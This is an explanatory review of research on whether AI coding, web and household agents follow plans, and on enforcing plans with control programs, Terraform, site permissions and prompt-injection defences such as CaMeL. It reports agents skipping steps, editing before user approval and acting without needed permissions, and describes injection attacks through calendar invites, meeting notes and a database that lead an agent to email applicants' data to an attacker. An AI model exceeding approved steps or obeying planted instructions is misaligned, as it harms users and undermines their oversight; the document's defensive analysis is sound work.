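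### Habits, long prompts and memorised answers

The 21,120 runs suggest three possible reasons why agents depart from a plan, and the evidence is strongest for training habits. Each model had a recognisable way of working without a plan, and when it departed from the plan in other settings, it tended to return to that way of working. For example, Devstral-small restored its usual order, and the DeepSeek models dropped the phases they normally skipped.

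*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. It tested 12 models on coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. For many of the rules, it first ran the tasks without the rule to see what agents did by default. Every model did worse on rules that went against its defaults than on the rules overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.9% overall and 78.6% on the rules against its defaults, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% and 77.0%. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points. Rules against defaults make up about half of the verdicts, so the gap between them and all the other rules is about twice as large.

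Part of that gap is unavoidable, because an agent can satisfy a rule that matches its habits without reading it. Rules that go against its habits may also be harder to follow for other reasons. But the models still followed those rules 66% to 79% of the time, so an instruction usually overrides a default. Huang and colleagues found that failures were concentrated among rules that require an action, as nearly all steps of a plan do.

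Long prompts are a weaker explanation, because they can't account for the differences between these four models. Devstral-small complied best even though its runs were by far the most complex, averaging 86 distinct actions, while DeepSeek-R1 complied least and averaged 14. Across runs, complexity and compliance had a very weak positive correlation, which should have been negative if prompt length were the explanation. Long prompts may still reduce a given model's compliance, since file contents, error messages and the agent's own notes are added to the prompt alongside the plan as a run grows. The success of reminders suggests that this matters.

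Reminders can also work for reasons unrelated to length. Repeating an instruction may make it seem more important, even in a short run. In conversations with older models, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift from the original goal levelled off and that reminders reduced it. This is also evidence against the idea that the plan steadily fades as the prompt fills up.

The third possible reason is that the models' training data included these bugs or SWE-agent's own workflow. A model that remembers a fix has little need for a reproduction test, and one that remembers the workflow will appear to follow the plan. The researchers suspect that a model remembers the fix when it produces a correct patch without the phases that should have led to it. Lower compliance on SWE-bench Pro is consistent with models remembering the workflow, but the problems there are also harder, and hard problems kept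 the DeepSeek models from reaching validation at all. The experiments can't separate the effects of memory from those of difficulty.

### From a generic plan to instructions that people wrote

SWE-agent's plan came with the harness and applied to every bug. Nobody had discussed it with the agent, corrected it or approved it. A model might follow a plan more closely if it came from its user, or if the model had stated the plan itself, because that plan would reflect what the model tends to do anyway.

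Four phases are also a coarse standard. An agent counts as navigating even if it reads the wrong files, and as validating even if the test it writes is useless. In the rate-limiting job, an agent could score a perfect 1 while editing the `billing` folder and counting requests separately in each of the four copies. The scores measure whether an agent did the right kinds of thing in the right order, but most of what a person puts into a plan is more specific.

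All four models were small or old by late 2026, so the exact rates at which they skipped parts of the plan shouldn't be applied to current agents. The finding that how closely an agent complies with a plan can differ from how much the plan influences it is less likely to become outdated.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on instructions closer to a shared plan. Another model played a developer who wanted a Java task done, often in set steps with required pauses for confirmation. A judge model scored how well the agent followed explicit instructions, including their order. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75 out of 100 in the researchers' own harness and 69 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 scored 70, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52. Gemini's faults included skipping or merging steps and making edits before the user had approved them. The scores are the judge's grades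 on 32 runs per agent and don't measure the percentage of steps followed.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was better than V4 Flash at stopping where it had been told to and staying within the permitted files. Flash relaxed those limits more often but finished more of the work, and its end results were graded higher, at 73 to Pro's 66. Both passed 87.5% of the automatic checks. A team that chose between them by finished work alone would pick the one that follows the agreed steps less closely.

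The same trade-off appears outside programming. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but in 254 of those the agent broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission it needed. The model that completed the most cases did not follow procedure best.

Evidence from real projects is rougher. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex followed the instructions that developers had written for coding agents in project files. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Among the larger categories, instructions about the development process had the lowest average compliance, at 34.0%, compared with 63.6% for instructions about how to write the code.

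The process figure is based on only 50 instructions, and the difference lost statistical significance when the researchers required more commits per instruction. People examined 94 of the checking scripts and found that only 67 tested what the instruction had asked for. The finding that few instructions were followed only some of the time is more reliable, since it held among instructions with at least five relevant commits. An agent that follows three of a project's rules may therefore be ignoring a fourth every time, and checking the three won't reveal it.

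Voria and colleagues also had to set aside many instructions because following them leaves no trace in the code. "Run the linter" (a program that checks code for common mistakes) is a clear instruction, but the commit looks the same whether or not the agent follows it. Reproducing a bug before fixing it can also leave no trace if the agent deletes its test afterwards.

Agents can also follow instructions too closely. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that follow an outdated project file even though the code contradicts it. Training contributes to this, because developers teach models to rank instructions above tool output to protect them from hostile text in files and web pages. The model treats the project file as an instruction and the code as tool output. The proposed remedy is a sentence in the user's own settings that gives existing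 code precedence when the two disagree.

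## Whether agents carry out the plans they declare, and what enforcing them changes

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow plans they write themselves for the task, rather than plans supplied by the harness. They also tested what happens when a program, rather than the model, controls the order of the work.

They compared three conditions:

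- With no plan, the agent gets the task and chooses one action at a time, looking at each result before the next.
- With the plan as text, a model names a kind of plan and writes one, and the same general agent then works with that plan in its prompt. Nothing makes the agent follow it.
- With the plan enforced, the model only names the kind of plan, and a router sends the task to a control program built for that kind. Oota and colleagues call this Planning-as-Routing.

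The model could choose among four kinds.

| Kind of plan | What the control program does |
|---|---|
| Predefined | Gets a full list of steps from a model and hands them out in order, without revising the list |
| Sequential | Hands out one step, then asks a model whether to continue, revise the rest or stop |
| Hierarchical | Has a model split the task into subgoals, up to three levels deep, and hands the smallest pieces to workers |
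| Search | Gets up to four rival plans, tries each from a fresh start, and has a judge model pick the best attempt |

The three models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They worked on 134 household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 from WebArena, and the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. No person read or approved the plans.

### One mug under two conditions

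In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. It declared a predefined plan:

1. Go to the countertop.
2. Pick up the mug.
3. Carry it to the sink.
4. Clean it.
5. Carry it to the coffee machine.
6. Put it in the machine.

With this plan as text, the agent went to one countertop, then to a second, where it took the mug. It then went to the sink, cleaned the mug, went to the coffee machine and put the mug in.

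To decide whether a run like this kept the plan's structure, a checking program drops any step that has no action to look for, then tries to match each remaining step to something the agent did. The run passes only if every remaining step has a match and the matches come in the declared order. Extra actions in between don't matter, so this run passes despite the detour to the first countertop.

If the predefined control program ran the same task, it would give a worker the overall task and the single step "Go to the countertop". The worker, which is the same model with narrower instructions, would look around, act and report back. The program would then give it the step "Pick up the mug", whether or not it had seen a mug. The program would never add a step such as "try the other countertop", so the worker would have to think of that itself while doing one of the six planned steps.

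### How often agents kept a plan given as text

The table shows the percentage of runs that kept the whole plan when the agent had it only as text.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| | Gemma | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
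| | Qwen | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| | Gemma | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| | Qwen | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

Oota and colleagues' abstract gives a range of 22–45% across three benchmarks. That range omits WebArena, where agents kept their plans most often, and Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Across all four benchmarks, the range is 12–68%.

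They attribute the higher WebArena rates to short plans, but their table doesn't support this. WebArena plans averaged 5.1 to 6.7 steps, compared with 4.6 to 5.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The checking program uses different matching rules for each benchmark, which may account for some of the gap and makes comparing the two risky.

Within each benchmark, agents in most cases followed long plans in full less often than short ones. This is partly because longer plans have more steps at which to fail. An agent that carried out each step 80% of the time would complete every step of a five-step plan in 33% of runs, and of a nine-step plan in 13%. Qwen's results on Mind2Web are close to these figures. On ALFWorld, Qwen's rate fell much faster, from 36.5% to 1.2%, so something besides the number of steps made long plans harder to follow. The longer plans there were often hierarchical, and may have belonged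 to harder tasks.

### Sensible departures that count as failures

Unlike the score for the SWE-agent runs, this rule gives no partial credit, so an agent that carries out nine of ten steps fails, just like one that ignores the plan.

The checking program also treats a revised plan as a broken one, because it compares the run with the original list. A sequential plan is supposed to change as the agent learns more, and both DeepSeek and Qwen declared sequential plans for most ALFWorld tasks. In the rate-limiting job, an agent that found a limiter in the web framework and used it would skip the step of counting requests and fail the check, even though using the existing limiter was a good decision.

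Search plans fit the rule even less well. One plan for heating a tomato and throwing it away had two routes, one starting at the fridge and the other at the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, moved on to the countertop and took the tomato from there, as anyone would. Read literally, the rule requires it to complete both routes, and so to heat and throw away the tomato twice. Oota and colleagues warn that their figures for search plans aren't comparable with the others. (This agent went wrong in earnest soon afterward. It kept opening and closing the microwave and never reached the bin.)

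Some planned steps aren't worth keeping. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compared plans that GPT-5 nano wrote for 104 web tasks with plans based on experts' notes. Of the steps the model wrote in ordinary language, 29.4% matched nothing in the experts' plans. The researchers also let the agent replan once if it repeatedly failed to reach a subgoal. The new plans resembled the experts' plans slightly less than the old ones did, but the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks. A model judged whether subgoals and tasks were completed, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to count every change of plan against an agent.

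People also disagree about what following a plan means. Two people checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs and gave the same verdict on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.35, and the checking program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.31 and 0.34). The percentages in the table are therefore rough. They show that agents often leave out or reorder steps they have just written, but not how often this is a mistake.

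### A step handed out may not be a step done

Oota and colleagues didn't apply the rule to enforced plans. The control program enforces the order by handing out the steps in sequence. But most workers' instructions call the step "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tell the worker to ignore it if the task needs something else. So the program determines which step a worker receives next, but only influences what the worker does with it. Magentic-UI's step counter has the same limitation.

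The share of planned steps that DeepSeek completed varied widely with the benchmark and the type of plan. On ALFWorld, it completed 87% of the steps in its predefined plans, and all of them in 59% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, its hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, of which it completed two, and it finished the entire plan in 0.5% of tasks. Yet it fixed more bugs with hierarchical plans (44.2%) than with any other kind. With sequential plans, it completed 100% of the steps and fixed 39.5% of bugs, but these plans are easy to complete because the model can rewrite them after every step.

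Agents could not carry out some of the missing steps because the researchers blocked them from running tests on SWE-bench Verified. The planners for predefined and sequential plans were instructed not to include tests, but the published instructions for the hierarchical planner don't include this ban. One hierarchical plan, for a bug in the web framework Django, included a test to reproduce the bug, then the specific tests for the fix, and then the full test suite. In other runs, the agent may have made the right edit early and reached its action limit before the later checks.

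### What enforcement did for success

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan as text | Model's chosen kind, enforced | Best single kind, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| | Qwen | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| | Gemma | 11.2% | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
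| | Qwen | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 5.2% (search) |
| | Gemma | 5.1% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.7% (predefined) |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| | Qwen | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| | Gemma | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| | Qwen | 33.2% | 33.8% | 40.4% | 57.7% (search) |
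| | Gemma | 31.8% | 30.4% | 43.2% | 37.8% (hierarchical) |

In the abstract's two main results, DeepSeek's score rises from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, and the share of bugs it fixes on SWE-bench Verified rises from 0.36 to 0.44. Both gains compare the plan as text with the single kind of plan that did best when the researchers forced it on every task. They could identify that kind only after seeing the results. When DeepSeek chose the kind of plan itself, it scored 0.72 on ALFWorld and 0.415 on SWE-bench Verified.

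Giving the agent a plan as text had little effect on its success. Compared with having no plan, success was higher in six of the 12 rows and lower in the other six, mostly by a few points.

Text plans may help more on tasks that an agent otherwise can't do. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) selected 158 WebArena tasks that agents without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts. A model then wrote a plan at the start, and the agent received it again at every step. The best pairing of planner and agent solved 10.7% of these tasks at least once in five tries. Five more tries without a plan might also have solved a few, but this pairing succeeded in 47% of its tries on the tasks it solved, which is too often for those successes to be rare luck.

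Zambrano and colleagues also compared these fixed plans with plans that the agent rewrote at every step. Agents that rewrote their plans often got into loops or marked subtasks as done too early. Agents with fixed plans were at least as consistent on the tasks they solved, but with two of the three models they solved fewer tasks.

Oota's SWE-bench setup was unusually restrictive, since the agents couldn't run tests and were limited to 24 actions. Alibaba Cloud reports 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified for the same Qwen model, more than twice its best result here, and the restrictions probably explain much of the difference. A control program might help less in a harness that lets the agent test its own work.

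### Keeping the plan, or a better control program?

DeepSeek's 44-point gain on ALFWorld is too large to credit to plan-keeping alone, because the search program also let it start over several times. To measure the effect of extra attempts, the researchers ran the agent without a plan three times on each task and had the same judge model choose among the results. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 44.0% to 52.6%, far below the 91.8% it reached with search, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the same procedure produced a 41.0% success rate, slightly more than search (40.0%) and not far below the hierarchical program (44.2%).

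The comparison also changes the kind of plan, which accounts for part of the headline gain. When DeepSeek had its plan as text on ALFWorld, it declared a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 tasks. Enforcing sequential plans on every task gave 63.3%, which is 15 points above the text plans. The rest of the 44-point headline gain came from switching to a different kind of plan. Qwen also favoured sequential plans, and the same comparison gives it a gain of 12 points. On SWE-bench Verified, nearly all of DeepSeek's text plans were predefined or sequential. Enforcing those kinds gave 37.2% and 39.5%, between one and four points above the text plans.

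Even this smaller gain may have a cause other than enforcement, because the sequential program also has a model reconsider the plan after each step. The predefined program never does this, so it comes closest to testing enforcement alone. With DeepSeek, it beat text plans by eight points on ALFWorld and one on SWE-bench Verified, but did ten points worse on WebArena. Gemma gained 36 points on ALFWorld, but it had scored only 15.3% with a text plan and may simply have needed to get the work in small pieces.

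Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from what the control programs add, such as fresh attempts, smaller assignments and revision between steps. Holding the agent to its declared plan probably helps in some settings and hurts in others, but the study can't isolate that effect, especially since most workers were free to ignore their steps. A cleaner test would give both kinds of agent the same written plan and the same number of attempts.

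In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared two ways of carrying out the same plan on tasks the agent had done before. They made each plan from a completed run, mixing short programs with written steps for anything that needed judgment. Either the model called each program itself, or a control program ran them in order and returned to the model only when it needed an answer or a program failed. Across 87 tasks, using the control program cut token use by 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21% with Claude Opus 4.8, but success didn't differ significantly. A plan made from a finished run contains few bad guesses, though, so the result may not extend to plans for unfamiliar work.

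Better-looking plans don't explain the gains either. A judge model rated ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the outcomes. DeepSeek's text plans scored 2.84 and its search plans 2.53, even though search solved nearly twice as many tasks. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's rating and success never exceeded 0.18. A person reviewing a plan before work starts has about the same information as the judge.

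### Models choose the kind of plan badly

In 11 of the 12 rows, a model that chose its own kind of plan did worse than one forced to use the best single kind throughout. Gemma on WebArena was the exception.

To test whether the choices at least suited the individual tasks, Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks at random, keeping its overall mix of kinds the same. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's real choices gave 72.1% and the shuffled ones 74.5%. The real choices did not beat the shuffled ones by more than chance could explain in any of the ten pairs of model and benchmark they tested.

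Letting the model reason for longer before choosing didn't reliably help, and DeepSeek's score on ALFWorld fell to 65.6%. Adding eight example tasks, each with the kind of plan that had worked, raised it to 81.2%. This was the largest improvement from examples in the study, but DeepSeek still scored below the 91.8% it got from using search every time.

There may be little to gain from choosing a kind for each task. If DeepSeek had picked a successful kind for every ALFWorld task that had one, its success rate would have been 95.3%, while running search three times and counting any success gave 97.8%. A harness developer could therefore test the four kinds on a sample of the intended work and build in the best one, instead of asking the model to choose each time. Search is an option only where the agent can start each attempt from the same state.

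## Plans that decide what the agent is permitted to do

Most of the workers in Oota and colleagues' control programs could ignore a step if they thought the task needed something else. But when Terraform, a program for setting up servers, databases and networks, applies a saved plan, it makes only the changes in that plan. An engineer describes the desired infrastructure in configuration files, and Terraform works out what to create, change or destroy to match it. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that the engineer can preview these changes, save them to a plan file and apply it later.

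Suppose the developer of the rate-limited service decides to keep the counts in a shared store, which needs a small database server. The saved plan might create one server of a stated size, let the four copies of the service connect to it, and destroy nothing. A colleague can review the file in the morning, and an automated job on another machine can apply it in the afternoon. Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation when it receives a saved plan, according to HashiCorp's *Command: apply*, and it doesn't accept new planning options, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. The plan therefore can't change between being reviewed and being applied.

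The infrastructure might change after a plan is saved, though. Terraform keeps a record of what it manages, and each new version of the record gets a higher serial number. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a saved plan contains the serial number of the record it started from. Before applying the plan, Terraform compares that number with the latest one and rejects the plan as stale if they differ.

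This check can be too strict. The user who started the thread ran two workflows at once on a shared configuration. The first left the record's content unchanged, yet Terraform still seemed to treat the record as new. The check can also miss changes, because it covers only Terraform's own record. If a colleague resizes the server through the cloud provider's website, the serial number stays the same and the old plan still passes.

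Terraform can enforce a whole plan because each step names an operation, an object and its settings in a form a program can carry out without interpretation. It is the "dumb executive" that Agre and Chapman described, and conditions suit one here because there are only a few kinds of operation and a record shows what the planner assumed. A plain-English step such as "count each key's requests in the server's memory" has neither advantage. Coding agents can also run Terraform, and Claude Code's auto mode by default blocks the agent from applying a plan that destroys resources.

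### Approving a list of websites

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, has used a plan in which only one part decides what the agent is permitted to do. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a "classic" side panel in which Claude turns the user's request into a plan before it starts. The plan lists the websites Claude would use and the approach it would take. The user can approve the plan, or choose "Make changes" and explain what to do differently.

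Once the user approves the list of websites, Claude can work on those sites without asking about each step, but it needs the user's approval for any other site. The extension keeps permissions for each site in its settings, so software can do a simple check of the page's address.

Anthropic says that Claude won't deviate from the plan without asking first, but its guide doesn't mention any check that compares Claude's clicks with the approach in the plan. As far as the guide shows, the approach influences what Claude does but doesn't restrict it.

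Claude still asks before some actions on approved sites, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information into a page. It is never allowed to make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files. These limits are the same for every plan, so approving a cautious plan doesn't tighten them.

Suppose the developer asks Claude to find out what customers think of the new rate limit, and approves this plan:

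- **Website:** `github.com`
- **Approach:** read the open issues that mention error 429, then summarise the complaints here.

If an issue links to a customer's own blog, Claude has to ask before opening it. But Claude can reply to an angry customer, or close an issue that looks like a duplicate, without leaving `github.com`, and neither action is among the guide's examples of things that need separate approval. Claude could stay within the site list and still speak to customers in public when the developer only wanted a summary. The list also covers far more than this project, because millions of other projects share the same address.

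Most subscribers no longer see this kind of plan. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic said its "Manually approve" mode worked through plan approval. The side panel has since become a session of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, where Claude doesn't write a plan for approval. In manual mode, Claude may ask a question or two and then requests permission for each action. The default is now an automatic mode in which Claude checks each action for safety. Anthropic keeps the classic panel only for companies on its Enterprise plan that haven't yet turned on Cowork.

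The new panel still has a button that allows everything on the current website. A user who clicks it gives Claude much the same permission as before, but without first seeing a description of the approach or a list of the other sites Claude expects to need. Users mostly lose information, since the description didn't restrict Claude much.

### Permissions for commands in Claude Code

A coding agent could use its plan to request permissions in a similar way. The rate-limiting plan might include a request to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, and the developer's approval would then cover only that command. Anthropic's description of plan approval in Claude Code doesn't mention permission requests of this kind.

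Developers can get the same effect by writing the permissions themselves. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code runs only tools the user has approved in advance. Anthropic's example is an unattended run that can read files and run `npm test`. The list of approved tools binds the agent much more tightly than an approved plan does, but the developer has to write it separately and keep it consistent with the plan.

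Anthropic has also made sure that the agent gets the plan the user approved. On 9 November 2026, it stopped hooks in Cowork's cloud sessions from replacing a plan's text on its way back to the model. Terraform's saved file offers a similar assurance, but Claude still has to interpret the text it receives.

### Fixing the steps before reading anything

Security researchers have a different reason to enforce plans, which is to defend against prompt injection. In this attack, someone puts text in a web page, email or file to make an agent that reads it do something other than its task. The attack is hard to prevent when the agent chooses each action after reading the last result, because any result can affect what it does next.

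Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably resist prompt injection while it depends on current kinds of language model. They therefore propose restricting what agents can do. In "plan-then-execute", one of their six designs, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written.

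In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The agent plans two actions, reading the calendar and emailing the boss at a fixed address. Someone who sends the user a calendar invitation can hide instructions in it, but they can't add a third action or change the recipient. They can still change what the email says, because the agent writes it after reading the calendar.

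The protection depends on how much of each action the plan specifies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that organises files and commits to using only the commands `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. If the plan doesn't specify which files, a hidden instruction could still make the assistant find private documents and move them to a public network drive using only those commands. A list of allowed websites has the same gap.

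A fixed list also rules out useful choices. An agent that answers questions from a database normally looks at the first result and decides whether it needs another query, which a fixed plan prevents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think email assistants lose little under a fixed plan, because the contents of a message should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. But a request to tell "my regular collaborators" about a holiday needs a plan that lets the agent send any number of emails to people it hasn't yet identified.

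### One email through CaMeL

A program can express that kind of flexibility. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their system CaMeL around this idea (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison, whose earlier design they improved on, explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

One of their examples is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. His address and the name of the document are both in the meeting notes. CaMeL would turn the request into a program roughly like this:

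```
notes    = find_file("notes from the last meeting")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_reader("the document Bob wants", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner, the model that writes the program, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program line by line. For lines 2 and 3, it passes the notes to another model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return an answer. The interpreter stores the answer without passing it to the planner.

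Suppose someone has added a sentence to the notes telling the agent to delete the user's files. The reader may well treat it as a genuine instruction, but the reader has no way to delete files, and the program has no line that deletes them.

An attacker might instead write a false address for Bob into the notes. The program would run the same five lines but send the document to the attacker. Willison's earlier design had this weakness because it separated the two models but didn't track where their answers came from.

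CaMeL tags each value with its source and who may read it. Anything made from that value also carries its tags, so the interpreter can trace `address` to the notes. Before running line 5, the interpreter applies a rule for sending email. If the address isn't trusted under that rule, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the message. The user has to notice that the address isn't Bob's, but the request is at least about the address, which is the one value that matters here.

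These checks depend on rules that somebody has to write and maintain. If the attacker changes the name of the document instead of the address, Bob will get the wrong file unless a rule forbids him to read it. In a passage Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because people have to write and maintain these rules and partly because they tire of approval requests. Willison, who has spent two decades around application security, finds such rules hard himself and is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users.

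The program also protects the user only from what the agent reads. If the planner misunderstands the request, the interpreter will run the mistaken program exactly as written. CaMeL doesn't need the user to read the program, so a plan can strictly limit what an agent does even when the user has hardly agreed to it.

### Security and completed tasks

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and Slack, plus attacks hidden in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, includes a rerun of CaMeL's released code on this benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But with no attack, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

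The rerun comes from a competitor, which had to adapt CaMeL's code to its own test setup, and the changes may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of how much CaMeL reduces task completion, because it tests five models with and without CaMeL. The tests used teams in which a lead agent hands work to specialists. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

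The researchers had turned off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so the fixed program itself probably caused most of this loss. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, whereas an ordinary agent can call the tool and look. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

On a version of AgentDojo for teams, CaMeL cut the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that gain came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, compared with 1.5% on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. For users of current models facing attacks like those in the benchmark, CaMeL may not be worth the lost tasks. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target have broken through every leading model tested on a large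 scale. CaMeL's restriction on new actions doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it is most valuable when an attacker has a strong reason to keep trying.

The few successful attacks show how a binding plan can stop binding when another agent is involved. In a demonstration, a user asked a lead agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The lead agent and the database agent both kept to their programs. The lead agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user. That agent planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

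The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. No attack then succeeded in their tests, but the average completion rate on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points. As with Grok Build's subagents, each agent may follow its own rules while the team does something the person never approved.

### Checking a program before it runs

Another advantage of a program over a written plan is that software can check it for missing steps before any work starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model checker, a tool that examines every path a simplified version of a program could take. In one example, a security team wants no computer disconnected from the network without approval. If any path through the agent's program disconnects a computer without an approval step, the checker reports that path and the planner tries again. CaMeL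 would normally detect the problem only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation.

Their rules can also require actions. For example, an agent that opens an incident ticket must close it or pass it on before finishing. For the rate-limiting job, a developer could require every path to run the tests after the last edit. The agent then couldn't start with a program that left out the tests, though it could still write tests that check nothing. The checker can reject safe programs because it simplifies loops and may include paths that could never occur.

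### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

CaMeL's approach is hardest to apply to computer use, where the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. The agent normally looks at the screen before each click, but the planner in a system like CaMeL isn't allowed to see it.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program in advance, with branches for what the screen might show, such as one for a page with a cookie banner and another for a page without one. As the program runs, a separate model looks at the screen and answers the planner's questions, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The method, called NOVA, instructs the planner to observe, verify and only then act. The table gives the average program size.

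| | CaMeL on AgentDojo | Computer use, basic instructions | Computer use, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 11 | 40 |

The extra branches increased the number of computer tasks completed at least once in three tries from 11 of 60 with the basic programs to 35 with the NOVA programs. About half of the steps in a computer-use program never run, because they cover situations that don't arise.

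An agent following a program fixed in advance still completed far fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. Foerster and colleagues tested 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete when it was free to look at the screen and choose each step. With a fixed program, it completed 31 of them (28%) on the first try and 62 (57%) in at least one of five tries. The second figure is relevant in practice only if somebody can tell which try worked and the failed tries did no harm, which is reasonable to assume when the task is changing a font but not when it is sending a message.

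The 28% probably makes the restriction look somewhat worse than it is. An unrestricted agent would also fail some of those 109 tasks on a second attempt, because luck partly determined which tasks were included. The models also date from 2025, and the results depended mainly on the planner, so newer models should do better, as they did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests.

A deceptive page can still cause the model that processes the screen to choose a harmful branch already in the fixed program.

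Foerster and colleagues also tested a less rigid system, Fides, in which the planner writes one step at a time but still can't see what the tools return. It completed about as many tasks in five tries. But it had to reread the whole history before each step and added 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent used, compared with 1.88 times for a program written all at once.

### Exact plans are hard to change and hard to read

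The more strictly software enforces the steps of a plan, the less the agent can adapt when something unexpected happens. Terraform rejects an out-of-date plan, and the engineer has to make a new one. CaMeL can handle an unexpected event only if the planner wrote a branch for it. An agent that reads its plan without software enforcing it can try something nobody planned for, which may help or do harm.

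Exact plans are also harder for most people to check. Foerster and colleagues point out that a user could inspect the whole program before it runs. A programmer could do that for the five-line email program, but few people would read 213 lines with 40 branches before letting an agent change a setting. Magentic-UI's developers chose not to write plans as Python programs for this reason.

A summary in plain language would help, but the person would be approving the summary while the software ran the program. The two could differ, much as the plan and its execution did in He and colleagues' currency task.

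Limits are easier to make both exact and readable. Anyone can understand "only use `github.com`" or "no writes to `billing`", and software can enforce either without knowing how the agent will do the rest of the job. They are short because they leave nearly everything else undecided, including whether the agent should reply to customers.

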